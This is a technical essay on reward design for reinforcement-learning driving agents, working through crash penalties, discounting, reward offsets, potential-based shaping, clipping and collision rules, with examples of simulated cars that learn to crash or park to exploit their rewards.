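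One of their examples is a simple case of an early-crash policy. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls. If crossing the shelf takes 5 units and the fall takes 1, then without discounting, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 6 points to make crossing the better choice, because the robot loses 5 points by crossing and gains 1 by falling.

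With discounting, the required penalty depends on the time constant τ, the time after which a reward counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 5.4 for τ = 10, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 59 for τ = 0.2. The penalty must be much larger at τ = 0.2 because the fall lasts five time constants, so the impact barely counts when the robot chooses to drive off the edge.

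The same effect appears in their simulated satellite, which loses at most 2 points per step for high speed and thruster use. With their discount factor of 0.6, these losses add up to at most 5, yet the satellite needs a penalty of 136. At this discount factor, a penalty seven steps away has only 2.8% of its original weight, so the penalty must be far larger when failure becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens.

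Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one failure inevitably leads to another, it is better to penalize the first one. For a car, this could mean applying the penalty when braking can no longer prevent the collision, rather than at impact.

Real traffic breaks an assumption behind both results, since another driver can hit a car that does everything right. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under disturbances if some controller is safe against all of them. If no such controller exists, they expect failure penalties to make the agent worse at its task, and they suggest limiting the risk of failure directly.

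### Tasks with chance and no discounting

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) addresses undiscounted tasks in which actions can have random results. In its simplest example, every step loses 1 point, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state also loses only 1 point, the best policy enters it. A penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice.

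A general formula for the penalty is (r_max − r_min) · D/K. D is the highest average number of steps the agent could take to end an episode, across all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. K measures how much the agent controls the outcome. It is 1 if the results of actions are fully predictable and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. At K = 0.1, the penalty has to be ten times as large as at K = 1.

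The formula can greatly overestimate the crash penalty needed. Without discounting, the earlier 200-step trip, with a step reward of −0.1 and a goal reward of 30, needs no crash penalty. The formula gives at least 30.1 × 200 = 6,020 because it allows for the agent earning the goal reward at every step. The trip is also a counterexample to the claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe.

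In practice they estimate the penalty during training. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, their algorithm replaces the reward with either the lowest value estimate so far minus the highest, or the lowest reward, whichever is lower. The penalty therefore grows as the agent discovers how much it can gain or lose. Thomas and colleagues also recalculate their penalty after every episode, using the rewards observed so far. With these methods, the designer doesn't need to know the reward range in advance, but a penalty estimated early in training can still be too small.

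### Can a fixed penalty be robust?

The developer of the ring-road project argues in *Reward Redesign* that no fixed collision penalty can robustly remove the incentive to crash, because the size required depends on the length of the episode and the scale of the reward. The same page provides the numbers to test this. With four cars, the largest possible errors in speed, spacing and acceleration lose 8.76 points per step, compared with about 0.5 in typical driving. The sufficient penalty for an immediate crash is then as follows:

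| Setting | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| Four cars, γ = 0.99 | 876 |
| γ lowered to 0.98 | 438 |
| γ raised to 0.999 | 8,759 |
| No discounting, 5,000 steps | 43,795 |
| Twenty cars, γ = 0.99 | 4,476 |
| Four cars, γ = 0.99, rewards no longer divided by 100 | 87,590 |

The figure in the top row rises from 876 to 1,184 if a collision can become unavoidable 30 steps before it happens. That figure would more than double if the extra penalty for small gaps applies at full size.

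The claim is too strong. If step costs are bounded and the discount factor γ is fixed below 1, a single penalty can be large enough for episodes of any length. But the developer is right that such a penalty is fragile. A designer who adds cars to the road or changes γ has to recalculate it, and nothing in the code would give a warning if they forgot.

The bound is also about 17 times the 50 points that typical driving would require. A designer could choose a penalty in between, but would need to know how much a car loses in the worst situation from which it can still recover. That is much harder to work out than the loss in the worst single step.

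### What a large penalty does to the value estimates

A penalty in the hundreds or thousands can make the value function harder to learn. Many algorithms reduce the squared error of their estimates, so an error of 200 points counts 40,000 times as much as an error of 1 point. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, a large correction after a crash can disturb its estimates for ordinary driving.

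The CARLA tutorial *Longer-term model results* gave or took away 1 point per frame and deducted 200 for a collision. It attributed its runaway value estimates to the size of the penalty, but that may be only part of the explanation. At γ = 0.99, every possible return under this reward lies between −200 and 100. If the estimates went far beyond that range, the learning process itself was unstable, although a large penalty could have triggered the instability.

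The tutorial considered dividing all the rewards by 200, so that a collision would lose 1 point and a slow frame 0.005. This would have shrunk every return by the same factor and left the best policy unchanged. Instead, the tutorial lowered only the collision penalty, from 200 to 1. The estimates became more stable, but a crash now lost the same as a single slow frame. For a car unable to exceed 50 km/h, the original penalty was above the break-even penalty of 100, but the new one was far below it.

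The tutorial doesn't report that its agents started crashing on purpose. They still repeated a single action constantly, and the best results came after a network of 3 million parameters replaced the one with 23 million. The example shows how a change meant to stabilize training can remove a sufficient penalty without anyone noticing.

Rescaling also shrinks the differences between good and slightly better driving, so small errors in the estimates can hide them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proposes handling safety and return separately. One value function tracks only whether a policy can ever reach an unsafe state, and the other estimates the return of policies that can't, so neither has to combine a huge penalty with small driving rewards.

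### Cars that learn to stand still

A car can also avoid a large collision penalty by not moving. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated car that loses 100 points per collision. Its designers set a minimum speed above zero, partly because the car could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that a car may stay still if the weight on its desired speed is too small. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* suggests that a car could learn to stay still if collisions are much more common than arrivals during training, because most updates are then negative and make actions such as strong acceleration less likely.

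The beginner from the earlier example shows how the size of the penalty matters. The car is 60 steps from a goal worth 10 points, loses 0.1 per step, and either arrives or crashes halfway. Now let the drive terminate after 60 steps, so that standing still loses 6 points. Without discounting, the results are:

| Crash penalty | Best alternative to driving | Success rate at which driving scores higher |
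|---|---|---|
| 1 | crash at once (−1) | 37.5% |
| 5 | crash at once (−5) | 25% |
| 6 | crash at once or stand still (−6) | 23% |
| 10 | stand still (−6) | 41% |
| 50 | stand still (−6) | 82% |
| 200 | stand still (−6) | 95% |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 removes the incentive to crash but makes it much harder for a beginner to learn to drive. Driving is most attractive to a beginner when the crash penalty equals the loss from standing still. Thomas and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off in simulated robots. With a larger penalty, the robots had substantially fewer safety violations, but their rewards increased more slowly.

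Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would trap an agent in a policy of staying still. They reply that a good starting policy could avoid the trap. A designer could also start training with a small collision weight and raise it gradually to its true value as the agent improves. The true value should reflect how much risk people would accept on a real road, and shouldn't depend on how well the agent drives. Because the weight ends at its true value, the temporary reduction doesn't change which policy is best in the end.

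Knox and colleagues did not test this proposal. The table suggests that a penalty below 6 brings back the incentive to crash, so a designer could start at about 6 and raise the penalty to 50 only when the agent succeeds in well over 82% of its drives. A learner that reuses stored experience would also need to update the old collision rewards at each increase, or it would keep learning from outdated penalties.

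### The racing car that parked

Standing still becomes even more attractive if it ends the episode. *TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, a project page, describes an agent in the racing simulator TORCS that learned to stop before difficult corners. The track is 3,600 metres long, with an S-curve at about 2,400 metres.

The penalty for a crash was at first fixed at 500 points, and every car that reached the S-curve crashed there. The logs show cars entering the curve at over 180 km/h and steering too late, which suggests poor control or excessive risk-taking. The project page attributes the crashes to the reward, since a car collected about 2,000 points for speed before losing 500 in the crash. But a car that got through the curve would have kept the 2,000 points and could have earned more, so it gained nothing by crashing.

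The developer changed the penalty to 200 points plus a tenth of the distance in metres. The new penalty is higher than the old one only beyond 3,000 metres, although the project page describes the change as an increase. At 2,400 metres, it is 440 points, less than before. About 35% of the cars then got through the curve. The developer had also doubled the bonuses for passing distance markers beyond 2,000 metres, which may explain the improvement better than the smaller penalty does.

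After the crash penalty was raised, the agent began to park. An episode also ended if the car stayed below 1 km/h for more than 150 steps, or about 3 seconds, with a penalty of only 10. The agent typically drove 1,000 to 2,000 metres, slowed down before a difficult section and stayed nearly stopped until the episode ended. These "stuck" endings made up 62% of all terminations, and crashes made up the other 38%.

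Whether parking pays depends on the chance of getting through. Let s be that chance, F the reward the car can expect afterwards, P the crash penalty and Q the penalty for getting stuck. Without discounting, attempting the corner scores higher than parking if

s > (P − Q)/(F + P)

For the S-curve, P is 440 and Q is 10. With a 35% chance of success, attempting the curve scores higher only if F is above about 790 points. The best run at this stage got 911 metres past the curve. At the earlier rate of reward, that distance would earn about 760 points, and the crash that ended the run would subtract 531. Parking was the better choice for most cars unless the bonuses were very large.

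The developer responded by ending the episode as soon as the speed fell below 20 km/h, still with a penalty of 10. The share of episodes that ended with the car stuck fell from 62% to 18%, the average speed rose from 45 to 82 km/h, and cars completed the track for the first time. However, the car could still end an episode with this low penalty by slowing down, and it no longer had to wait. The final reward function rewarded speed only above 30 km/h and added a small bonus for every step, and the developer changed several training settings around the same time. Any of these changes could have reduced the parking. Over the whole project, 37 of 4,349 episodes reached the finish.

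### Comparing every way to end a drive

Raising the crash penalty does nothing about the other endings. Suppose a car loses 0.5 per step whatever it does, γ is 0.99, and the designer has set a crash penalty of 60:

| What the car does | Penalty at the end | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Drives forever | none | −50 |
| Crashes at once | 60 | −60 |
| Stops and gets stuck after 150 steps | 10 | −41 |
| Leaves the road at once | 25 | −25 |
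| Slows down, where this ends the drive at once | 10 | −10 |

The penalty makes crashing score lower than driving on, but each of the other endings still scores higher than driving on. Every termination therefore needs its own comparison, and that comparison must include any reward lost before the termination.

A designer can remove a low-penalty ending by raising its penalty to match that of a crash. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a CARLA task in which a collision and near-standstill after 10 seconds each lose 100 points and end the drive. In the formula for the racing car, P − Q is then zero, so any chance of getting through a difficult corner makes the attempt worthwhile. Equal penalties prevent parking, but they also give the agent a reason to try a manoeuvre with a 99% chance of a collision when it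 could have stopped. A designer who wants the car to stop when continuing is unsafe has to keep the penalty for stopping below the crash penalty but above the loss from driving on.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* effectively sets a minimum penalty for ending a drive by collision. The penalty for hitting another car is the random coefficient described earlier multiplied by (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), and collisions with the road border have a separate coefficient. Only coefficients of at least 0.5 end the drive, so a car that ends its drive by collision always loses at least half a point. The stated purpose is realism, since a real drive ends after a collision. Because the two coefficients vary independently, a car might lose less by hitting the border than by hitting another vehicle, and checking only the vehicle penalty would not reveal this.

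A time limit that counts as a termination needs the same check, because a car may lose less reward by waiting for time to run out than by attempting the route.

A few of the CARLA papers in the survey by Delavari and colleagues end an episode when the accumulated reward falls too low. These endings are harder to assess because the remaining loss changes during the drive. If an episode ends once the car has lost 20 points, a car at the start of its drive has all 20 left to lose, but a car that has already lost 18 has only about 2. The second car can end its drive by driving badly for a few more steps, and it will lose fewer points than almost any crash penalty would deduct. Unless its observations include the running total, the agent also can't tell these two situations apart, so its value estimate for the same stretch of road will be an average of both.

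## Shifting rewards so that driving is not a net cost

### An offset is a penalty for ending the drive

A designer can also remove the incentive to crash by adding a constant, the reward offset b, to the reward for every ordinary step. If the ring-road car loses 0.5 points per step, an offset of 0.5 brings the loss to zero, so ending the drive early no longer avoids any loss.

Suppose an episode has T ordinary steps before the one that ends it. The offset adds

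b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The term b/(1 − γ) is the same for every episode, so it can't affect which policy scores highest. The rest is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) that the agent receives when the episode ends. Adding an offset therefore ranks policies the same way as penalizing every ending by that amount.

With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 50. The ring-road car already loses 1 point for a collision, so its crash now counts as if it cost 51 points, just above the break-even penalty of 50. The smallest offset that removes the incentive is c − (1 − γ)P, or 0.49 for this car. (If the code adds the offset to the crash step as well, the equivalent penalty is 49.5 instead of 50.)

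Unlike a fixed crash penalty, the penalty equivalent to an offset adjusts to the discount factor. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this car's break-even penalty to 500, and the same offset of 0.5 becomes equivalent to a penalty of 500. With an offset of b and no discounting, ending a drive with n steps left loses bn points, so the equivalent penalty also adjusts to the length of the episode.

The offset also covers the endings that a crash penalty leaves open. For the car in the earlier comparison of endings, which loses 0.5 per step and has a crash penalty of 60, an offset of 0.5 changes the returns as follows:

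| What the car does | Return without the offset | Return with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Drives forever | −50 | 0 |
| Crashes at once | −60 | −60 |
| Stops and gets stuck after 150 steps | −41 | −2 |
| Leaves the road at once | −25 | −25 |
| Slows down, where this ends the drive at once | −10 | −10 |

Driving on now has the highest return, and the designer didn't have to find each ending and set its penalty separately. But this works only because the car loses exactly 0.5 at every step. If the loss rises to 2 points per step in heavy traffic and stays there, an offset of 0.5 still leaves a loss of 1.5 per step, and endings with small penalties become attractive again.

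### Arriving ends the drive too

Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the equivalent penalty applies to arrival as well. An agent that has nearly reached its destination can collect the goal reward G or keep collecting the offset. Arriving scores higher only if

G > (b − c)/(1 − γ)

On the earlier 200-step trip (c = 0.1, G = 30, γ = 0.99), with a crash penalty of 3, different offsets have these effects:

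| Offset b | Crash at once | Drive to the goal | Drive on without ever arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −4.6 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −3 | −0.3 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −3 | 21.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 38.7 | 40 |

Driving to the goal is the best of the three behaviors for any offset between about 0.02 and 0.4. Above that range, the agent does better by circling the block. If the penalty for standing still is no larger than the penalty for driving, too large an offset also rewards the car for never moving.

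The upper limit on the offset falls from 0.4 at γ = 0.99 to 0.13 at γ = 0.999, so an offset of 0.3 that worked at 0.99 would make the agent avoid its destination at 0.999. The designer therefore has to recheck the offset when γ changes if the trip has a destination, but not if the road has none.

One fix is to add b/(1 − γ) to the goal reward. With an offset of 0.5, the goal reward in the example rises from 30 to 80, driving to the goal scores 45.4, and arriving is again better than circling. This is equivalent to leaving the step rewards and goal reward unchanged and raising the penalty for every other ending by 50.

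An offset also makes driving a better option than crashing for a beginner. In the earlier example of a car 60 steps from its goal, driving scored higher than crashing at once only if the agent succeeded in more than 25% of its drives. An offset equal to the step cost of 0.1 raises the score for a crash halfway from −8 to −5, the same as for an immediate crash, and the score for an arrival from +4 to +10. Driving then scores higher than crashing at once for any success rate above zero. But standing still scores 0, and driving scores higher than that only with a success rate above 33%.

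### When shifting rewards is harmless

According to the Farama Foundation's note on highway-env, a shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged. By the derivation above, this is true if the agent can't influence T, because only the γᵀ · b/(1 − γ) term of the offset can affect how policies rank. The agent can't influence T if the drive never ends or always ends after the same number of steps. In most highway-env tasks, a collision ends the episode, so T depends on how the car drives.

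The note's subsequent warning about negative rewards is therefore correct, as is the choice of a range from 0 to 1, but the range helps because the shift changes which policy is best. The two highway speed rewards compared earlier, (v − 40)/40 and (v − 80)/40, differ by 1 point per step. At γ = 0.99, switching from the negative version, (v − 80)/40, to the other has the same effect as adding 100 points to the penalty for every ending.

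Unlike adding a constant, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the ranking. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy. Its abstract mentions the "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory", which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A reader could easily make the mistake of assuming that both operations also preserve the optimal policy in a task with crashes, which is what the highway-env documentation states.

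In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out the same gap in earlier research on reward shifts. They note that shifting all rewards by the same amount can change the optimal policy when an episode can end.

### Potential-based shaping

The main result of Ng and colleagues concerns a more flexible way to change rewards. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Each step then receives an extra reward of

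F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the task.

The extra rewards cancel each other out. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it loses again on the way down. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what remains when an episode ends after N steps:

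shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so they affect the potential of the final state, Φ(s_N), but not that of the starting state, Φ(s₀). Grześ concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops.

He illustrates this with two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of zero, at γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is about 110 for the first exit and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to take the wrong one. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the extra reward on the final step, but found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the same differences can arise one step before the exit.

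A constant offset is a special case of this formula. Müller and Kudenko show that adding b to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −b/(1 − γ). Substituting this potential into Grześ's formula gives exactly the offset's effect on the return, including the penalty at the end. The offset changes the best policy because the final state keeps this potential rather than having zero potential.

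Suppose the developer of the ring-road project followed Grześ's rule. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, ordinary steps would earn about 0 instead of −0.5. At a collision, the potential would rise from −50 to 0, so the car would receive 50 points minus its penalty of 1, or +49 in total, which is the same advantage that crashing had before the change. Correct potential-based shaping can't remove an incentive to crash, because it preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is to crash.

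Shaping is more useful when good driving already scores highest but the agent has trouble finding it. Even then, a beginner still scores three points less for crashing halfway than for crashing immediately, because shaping changes the total for every drive from the same starting point by the same amount. But it gives the agent feedback during the drive instead of at the end, which can help an algorithm that bootstraps.

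A common progress reward, one point per metre, is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the distance covered as the potential. In most driving rewards, a car that crashes after 100 metres keeps its 100 points. Under Grześ's rule, it would lose them at the crash, and a car that arrived would lose its progress points too. Only the other rewards would then determine which drive was better.

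Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. A program that correctly bootstraps at a time limit doesn't need the rule there, because its value estimate for the last state already accounts for that state's potential.

### Side effects on learning

An agent can learn at very different speeds from two rewards that have the same best policy. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this with Q-learning in a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the true value of each square as its potential, which is the best potential possible. Every correct move then earned zero and every wrong move earned less. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when its initial value estimates were all zero, but failed to do so within 100,000 training steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

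If an offset raises all rewards, estimates that start at zero are too low compared with the returns the agent can earn. Whatever the agent tries first then looks better than everything it hasn't tried, so an agent that explores by following its estimates could stick with the first tolerable way of driving it finds. Estimates that start too high instead make the agent try every action, possibly many times, before it rules any out.

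Müller and Kudenko also warn about shifting the potential of every state except the final ones. This preserves the optimal policy, but it can add a large reward or penalty whenever an episode ends, so that early in training the agent either seeks out any ending or avoids them all, including the goal. The 49 points for a collision on the ring road are such a reward.

An offset also makes it more harmful to treat the time limit as a termination. If driving is worth about 90 points at every moment, doing so drops the target for the last step to about 1. An agent that can't see how much time is left can't predict this drop. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated walking robots, whose episodes lasted 20 seconds (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They changed the standard programming interface to detect time limits,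 so that the algorithm could bootstrap when an episode timed out.

### Flow and the ring-road redesign

Flow, a software library for reinforcement learning in traffic, contains a reward that its documentation describes as designed to punish collisions and other early endings. It compares the speeds of all cars with a desired speed:

R = max(D_max − D, 0)/D_max

The cost D is the square root of the summed squared speed errors, and D_max is its value when every car stands still. Flow calculates the reward as 1 − D/D_max, but sets it to 0 if a failure occurs.

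With four cars and a desired speed of 15 m/s, the reward is 1 when all of them drive at 15 m/s, 0.8 at 12 m/s and, despite the offset, 0 when all are stationary. A crash therefore neither raises nor lowers the return of stationary traffic.

The protection works only while the total reward stays above zero. Flow also has a penalty for nearly stationary cars, meant to discourage agents from stopping to exploit the reward. Suppose a designer adds this penalty at its default weight of 1, and one of the four cars stops while the others keep driving at 15 m/s. The speed reward is 0.5 and the penalty is 1, so the total is −0.5 per step. If the car stays stopped for long, ending the episode again scores higher than continuing.

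The ring-road developer adopted the principle from EnduRL, another ring-road project that uses Flow's function. In *Reward Redesign*, J is the sum of the old penalties for speed, spacing and acceleration, before the division by 100, and the new reward is

r = max(J_max − J, 0)/J_max

J_max is the largest cost the three parts can reach. With four cars, it consists of:

- 675 for speed, from three cars that each miss the target by 15 m/s;
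- 200 for spacing, from a gap error of 20 metres with a weight of 0.5;
- 0.9 for acceleration, from 3 m/s² with a weight of 0.1.

The total is 875.9. A typical step, with a J of about 50, now earns 0.94 instead of −0.5. A collision earns 0 and ends the drive.

In the old units, this is an offset of 8.76 points per step. At γ = 0.99, it is equivalent to a collision penalty of 876 points, the sufficient penalty calculated in the previous section. The redesign therefore penalizes collisions as much as the worst case requires without putting a large number into the reward. The program calculates J_max from the number of cars, so the developer doesn't have to update it by hand when that number changes.

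The worst case also determines how much the agent's own driving affects the reward. With four cars, a gap 7 metres too long reduces the reward by 0.028. With twenty cars, J_max is about 4,476 and the same error reduces the reward by 0.005. The agent has to learn from much smaller differences in reward, although the incentive not to crash is as strong as before.

*Reward Redesign* doesn't show how much the shift itself achieved, because the developer proposed switching SUMO's safety checks back on at the same time. Those checks prevent nearly all collisions, so almost every drive lasts the full 5,000 steps. A shift then adds about the same amount to every drive and can't make good driving more attractive. Even without a shift, the agent had an incentive to drive well with the checks on, because losing 500 points is better than losing 2,500. The page argues that it had none because it could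 never earn a positive reward. EnduRL also trained with the safety checks on, so it doesn't test the shift either. The later runs with the checks off are better evidence, but they weren't a controlled test.

### Multiplying penalties instead of subtracting them

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, keep ordinary steps from becoming negative without paying the car for time. Their reward is

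r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completed in this step. Each factor p is 1 if the car follows a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the episode. T is a small penalty at the end of the episode, which is 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car covers 2 metres of a 1-kilometre route while speeding. The progress is worth 0.2 points, and a speeding factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.1. If the designer had subtracted a penalty of 0.3 instead, the car would have lost 0.1 points on that step. With multiplication, no step before the end of the drive has a negative reward, however badly the car drives, so it has no losses to avoid by crashing early.

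A car that crashes loses the reward for any progress it could still have made. With 60% of the route left, it loses up to 60 points without discounting, plus the 1-point penalty. A stuck car earns 0 by waiting and −1 by crashing, so it has no reason to crash, though an ending with T = 0 would earn it the same as waiting.

The small value of T also makes it easier for an untrained agent to start driving. Without discounting, a car that stands still earns nothing, while a car that moves and then crashes has a positive return if it covers more than 1% of the route, or 10 metres of a kilometre, before crashing. Jaeger and colleagues chose the size of T so that, early in training, the agent wouldn't be penalized for starting to drive. For the same reason, factors for rules that an untrained agent can't yet avoid breaking, such as comfort, have to stay above zero.

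Multiplicative penalties have no effect while the car isn't making progress, because its reward is already zero. Jaeger and colleagues note that a penalty factor can remain in force for several steps, so that what the car does wrong while stationary reduces its reward once it moves again.

The total reward for progress is limited to 100 points, so the car cannot collect more by delaying its arrival. Jaeger and colleagues had seen agents do this with the reward of Roach, an older driving agent. Much like the reward by Toromanoff and colleagues, Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. It rewards a car for standing still at a red light, and some agents learned to wait through the short green phases to collect this reward again when the light turned red.

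Jaeger and colleagues did add a constant reward for every frame in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Without the constant, the car would earn nothing after arriving and have little reason to keep avoiding violations. Because arrival doesn't end the episode, the equivalent penalty applies to serious violations but not to reaching the goal.

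*CaRL* compares its reward with Roach's in CARLA, using the driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor for each violation. With 256 samples per learning update, the driving score was 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the new one. With 1,024 samples, it was 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the new one. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the collapse with Roach's reward to a local optimum in which the car didn't drive on many routes. The two rewards differ in almost every part, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping step rewards non-negative.

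*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) similarly multiplies two terms to reward walking robots. The first is a number between 0 and 1 that rewards low energy use, and the second is 1 while the robot stays within set bounds and 0 otherwise.

### Clipping negative totals

A cruder method is to clip the total reward, replacing it with zero whenever it is negative. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training walking robots, does this by default. It is based on legged_gym, the code that Rudin and colleagues released, and keeps most of its conventions. Its *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows that the program sums all the reward terms before clipping. According to its *legged_robot.py*, the program clips the total before adding any penalty for ending the episode, so clipping doesn't cancel that penalty.

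This removes the incentive to end the episode, since no ordinary step loses anything. But it also removes the differences between bad steps. The reward by Toromanoff and colleagues shows the effect. The beginner from the first section drives at 10 km/h instead of 40, 1.5 metres off the path and 5 degrees off course:

| Driving | Original reward | Clipped at zero | With an offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
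| Beginner | −0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Beginner who corrects the heading | −0.125 | 0 | 0.875 |
| The same, 0.5 metres off the path | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Perfect driving | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With clipping, correcting its heading doesn't change the beginner's reward until it fixes its position too. The offset preserves every difference in reward. The lowest possible total under this reward is −1, so an offset of 1 also keeps every step from being negative, but it rewards the car for lasting longer, which clipping doesn't.

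Clipping can also change which way of driving scores highest, because it reduces the penalty for the worst steps. Suppose a reckless manoeuvre earns 0.8 per step for five steps and then loses 2 per step for another five. Its total is −6 without clipping and +4 with it. Careful driving at 0.3 per step totals 3 over the same ten steps, so the reckless manoeuvre scores higher only with clipping.

The effect of clipping depends on how often the total reward is negative. In the examples from LeggedGym-Ex, penalties for things like abrupt movements have much smaller weights than the rewards for following a speed command, so clipping may mostly affect robots that have barely learned to move. A driving reward made up largely of penalties, like the original ring-road reward, would be clipped to zero at almost every step, so the car would learn almost nothing from it.

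LeggedGym-Ex also recommends turning each error into a positive reward of exp(−error/σ), where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The reward never reaches zero, and better steps still earn more than worse ones. But for large errors it barely changes, which is almost the same drawback as clipping. Reducing an error from 6σ to 5σ raises the reward by only 0.004, compared with 0.63 for reducing it from σ to zero.

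### Tests of the shift alone

None of these driving projects reports a comparison in which only the offset differed. Kobayashi's pendulum experiment is a much cleaner test of a shift, although it lowered the rewards instead of raising them.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested different offset sizes on simulated walking characters, which received a constant bonus for every time step in which they hadn't fallen. The default bonus of 1 clearly outperformed both no bonus and a larger one. Without a bonus, the characters had too much difficulty discovering a basic walk. With the larger bonus, they learned to keep their balance but never took a step. This fits the calculations for the 200-step trip, where an offset could also be too small or too large, but the comparison is limited because the characters fell by accident, while the car can drive and crashes on purpose.

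A designer could test this directly on the ring-road task by turning off SUMO's safety checks, keeping the original reward and collision penalty, and training agents with offsets from 0 to 1. If the average step cost is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, early crashes should disappear at an offset of about 0.49. Unlike a reduced step cost, an offset preserves the reward differences between good and bad driving, so the designer could compare how well the cars drive as well as when they crash.

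## Letting the episode continue after a collision

A larger crash penalty and a reward offset both make crashing a less attractive way to end the drive. A designer can also let the drive continue after a crash. The car then either halts where it crashed or drives on with a penalty, and these two rules give it quite different incentives.

### Halting the crashed car

Suppose the simulator stops a car where it crashed and keeps subtracting the step cost c until a fixed step T. If the crash penalty P comes on top of the ordinary step cost, a crash after k steps has a return of

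−c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏP

The first term is the return of a car that stands still until step T without hitting anything. A crash is therefore worse than standing still by γᵏP, whatever the step cost, so even a small crash penalty is enough.

The table applies different rules to the earlier 200-step trip, with c = 0.1, a goal reward of 30, a crash penalty of 3, γ = 0.99 and T = 500:

| What the car does | Return |
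|---|---|
| Drives to the goal | −4.6 |
| Stands still without crashing | −9.9 |
| Crashes at once, and the simulator removes it | about −3 |
| Crashes at once, halts and keeps losing the step cost | −12.9 |
| Crashes at once, halts and loses nothing more | about −3 |
| Crashes at once, then drives to the goal | −7.6 |

Removing the car after a collision has the same effect as ending its episode, because the car receives no further rewards. The agent can still gain by crashing early if ordinary steps have negative rewards and the collision penalty is below the break-even value. The same is true if the simulator halts the car and stops giving it negative step rewards, even though the wreck stays on the road.

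The horizon T also must not depend on the crash. If the simulator resets the scene as soon as every car has crashed, the cars can again avoid the remaining negative step rewards by crashing early. If the code replaces the ordinary reward with the crash penalty instead of adding the two, the difference from standing still becomes γᵏ(P − c), so crashing is worse than standing still only if P is larger than c.

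In the ring-road task, if the crashed cars halted and the episode continued, a crash would be much worse than a brief stop in moving traffic. The wreck would block the only lane, and the three cars whose speeds count toward the reward would all end up stationary. The penalty would be at least 6.75 points per step instead of about 0.5, for a discounted total of at least 675 points at γ = 0.99.

Halting the car after a crash while the episode continues also helps a beginner, but doesn't guarantee that it learns to drive. In the earlier example, the car is 60 steps from a goal worth 10 points, with a crash penalty of 5, a step cost of 0.1 and no discounting. If a crashed car keeps losing reward until step 60, every crash scores −11, whether it happens at once or halfway. Trying to drive is then better than crashing at once for any success rate above zero. But standing still scores −6, and driving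 beats that only if the success rate is above 33%. An offset equal to the step cost gave the same threshold.

### Ignore, stop or remove

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* discusses three collision rules in GPUDrive, a simulator in which up to 64 cars share one policy, which trains by driving among copies of itself (self-play). The scenarios come from recordings of real traffic and last 91 steps, or about 9 seconds. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. There is no penalty per step.

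| Rule | Advantage | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore: the car drives on | The agent sees a wide range of situations | Value estimates may become too pessimistic, and many of the situations are useless |
| Stop: the car halts | Closest to a real collision | Other cars must learn to drive around it |
| Remove: the car disappears | Simple | Some states are hard to reach, and early training consists of many very short episodes |

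The researchers let episodes continue after collisions in both training and testing, and penalized each collision. In 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, the cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%. The paper reports no comparable runs with the other two rules, so these results show that continuing after a collision can work, but not that it works best.

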